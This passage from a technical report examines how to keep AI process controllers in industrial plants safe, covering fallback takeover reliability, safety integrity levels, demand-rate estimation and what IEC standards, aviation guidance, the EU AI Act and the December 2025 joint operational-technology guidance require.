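A less reliable AI controller therefore raises the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3 for the same tank and the same accident. Better protection can compensate only up to a limit. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's general part, allows no claim below 0.00001 failures per demand, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours, for a single safety system of this kind.

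The measure changes because D × p can overstate the risk when demands are frequent. Suppose a hidden fault disables the safety system once in 100 years on average, and engineers test the system every year. It is then out of action for about 0.5% of the time, so p is 0.005. But once a demand has met the fault and caused an accident, somebody will repair it, so the fault cannot cause accidents more often than it occurs. If λ is the fault rate, T the time between tests, and demands arrive at random,

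hazard rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]

| Demands a year | Accidents according to D × p | Accidents according to the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One in 2,000 years | One in 2,067 years |
| 1 | One in 200 years | One in 272 years |
| 10 | One in 20 years | One in 111 years |
| 100 | One in 2 years | One in 101 years |

When demands are rare, the two results nearly agree, and more frequent tests reduce the risk. As demands become more frequent, the hazard rate approaches the fault rate, and yearly tests hardly help.

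That ceiling applies only to faults that persist until somebody repairs them. A takeover can also come too late because other programs happen to be using the memory, and the ceiling doesn't cover this risk because it recurs with every takeover. If one takeover in 1,000 is too late, 100 demands a year cause about one accident every ten years, however often engineers test the valve. An AI controller that often triggers its fallback is therefore most dangerous when the fallback is most likely to fail by acting too late.

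A takeover is not a demand if the plant would have stayed safe without it, as when a watchdog trips on a harmless delay. Engineers who count every takeover as a demand will overestimate D, which is cautious but may lead them to buy protection they do not need. A fallback that runs the plant much of the time, as conventional control did on two of Shamseldein's simulated grids, is more than a backup. IEC 61508 has a continuous mode for functions that keep a plant safe as part of normal operation, and the hourly limits apply there too.

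D is hard to estimate for a new model. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, t years without a demand show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/t a year. The AI controller at Yokkaichi ran for more than four years without a reported model-related problem. Even if there were no demands in that time, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 a year. Supporting a claim of one demand in ten years would take 30 years of operation without a demand, or one year at 30 similar plants. An update to the model may reset the count.

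### Standards written for AI and for complex functions

The third edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly. The 2025 draft refers to three classes of software technology, which TR 5469 introduced:

- Class I covers AI that developers can build and assess with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that also needs additional methods, which experts can identify.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

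The draft applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, though its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. These classes matter if AI performs the safety function, but much less if a conventional fallback performs it and the AI controller is not counted toward risk reduction.

TS 22440 will turn the subject of TR 5469 into requirements. Like TR 5469, its first part covers conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Developers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards. ISO/IEC still listed the third part, which contains examples, as a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before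 all the guidance for class II is ready.

For the switch, TR 5469 has sections on detection mechanisms and on a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. Aviation has a more specific document, ASTM F3269, a standard practice whose 2021 edition covers aircraft systems with complex functions. It describes *runtime assurance*, the aviation term for designs like Simplex, and adds a component that checks incoming data, which addresses the danger that a monitor and a fallback both rely on a faulty sensor. The practice suits neural networks, but it is written for aircraft, and a plant's assessor need not accept it.

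Aviation authorities also have guidance on interference between processor cores. Europe's regulator, EASA, published AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the US regulator, the FAA, published the matching AC 20-193 in 2024. Applicants have to find and deal with each path by which one core can slow another. They also have to verify that every program has enough time when all the software runs together in its final configuration. If they show that the computer reliably isolates the programs from one another, they may test the programs separately.

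This guidance sets no maximum slowdown, but following it would have exposed the extreme slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3, because timing one program running alone on a shared chip does not satisfy it. Engineers who put a fallback and an AI controller on the same processor in a water plant could reasonably apply the same requirement.

Nuclear regulators have so far published principles, not detailed rules. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US regulators issued a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. In the paper, the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences if it fails and how autonomous it is. By those criteria, a model that drafts maintenance schedules for engineers to approve needs far less evidence than one that moves a valve in a cooling circuit. The paper gives no timeout or response time for a fallback.

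### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, but AI may also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment.

It is not obvious whether an AI controller is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An AI controller that could overfill a dangerous tank seems to fit the second part of the definition. But the introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly without being necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A controller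 that runs the pumps fits that description poorly. An operator could also argue that a reliable fallback prevents the controller's failure from endangering anyone. Cooley (2026), a law firm, reports that amendments adopted in 2026 include clarifications of scope, so operators should check the amended wording before relying on either reading.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and enable people to oversee the system, including by stopping it in a safe state. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Technical redundancy can provide this resilience and "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the word "may" means that providers can achieve it in another way. The Act doesn't require a fallback controller or a watchdog, and it doesn't specify how quickly a takeover must happen.

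These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards before the duties begin.

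### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice for plant operators is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US agency wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other bodies from six countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

The guidance warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of these environments. The requirements vary by sector and matter more when the AI takes an active part in control. It advises operators to test an AI system's delays before installing it, as they would for any new control equipment. They should also ensure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for leaving AI control, for instance when its outputs fall below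 performance or safety limits. Their safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

CISA and its partners also advise limiting active control by AI without a *human in the loop*, a person who takes part in the decision. That advice is difficult to combine with fast control. The agencies note that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the earlier tank example, the AI controller could use little more than half the tank when an operator was the only fallback. For a fast process, a person can approve the limits in advance and later approve the return to AI control, but an automatic fallback has to respond first.

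The agencies also recommend designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. This works for forecasts and maintenance advice, but an AI controller on an outside server has to send commands back in. A PLC that fetches only the newest command and checks that it is recent and within limits would restrict this inbound access.

The agencies say, in unusually firm wording, that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They cite reliability concerns, particularly that models can invent plausible but false information, but present no test results. They also do not define a safety decision. Deciding whether to shut down a reactor is clearly one, but proposing a new setpoint within fixed limits, as a language model does in Alhazmi's simulation, arguably is not, provided that conventional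 equipment enforces the limits.

The guidance gives no values for timeouts or thresholds. Its few figures, such as an 80% limit on network bandwidth use, come from a fictional example about generator maintenance.

### What is binding

The AI Act is law, while the IEC, ISO and ASTM documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract refers to them. Such references are common enough to give the main functional safety standards real force. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has met its legal duty to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable (Ladkin, 2008). In the United States, workplace safety rules for plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals require equipment to follow recognised good engineering practice, and the regulator has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. The same rules require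 a written procedure for managing process changes, which would be a natural way to review updates to an AI controller.

| Document | Status | Figures it sets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract refers to it | Failure limits for each level, ratings for watchdogs | The level a function needs, the timeout |
| IEC 61511 | Same | Maximum credit for an ordinary control system | The process safety time |
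| TR 5469 | Advice | None for takeovers | How to design and time the switch |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary unless an authority accepts or requires it | None for a plant | The limits and the response time |
| AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193 | One accepted way to meet binding aviation rules | No maximum slowdown | The time budget of each program |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | Advice | None for takeovers | The evidence each use needs |
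| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties for infrastructure from December 2027 | None for takeovers | Whether to have a fallback at all |
| December 2025 joint guidance | Advice | None for takeovers | All thresholds for leaving AI control |

Binding technical rules for one sector can be more exact. North American rules, for example, require new grid data at least every six seconds, but this applies to the data that balancing depends on, whether or not AI uses them. None of the documents in the table sets a watchdog timeout, an execution bound or a maximum number of takeovers for an AI controller. A single figure would make little sense for both a substation that has 3 milliseconds to send a message and a tank that takes 30 seconds to overflow. A regulator could still require each operator to state these values, justify them from the process safety time and test them by injecting faults.
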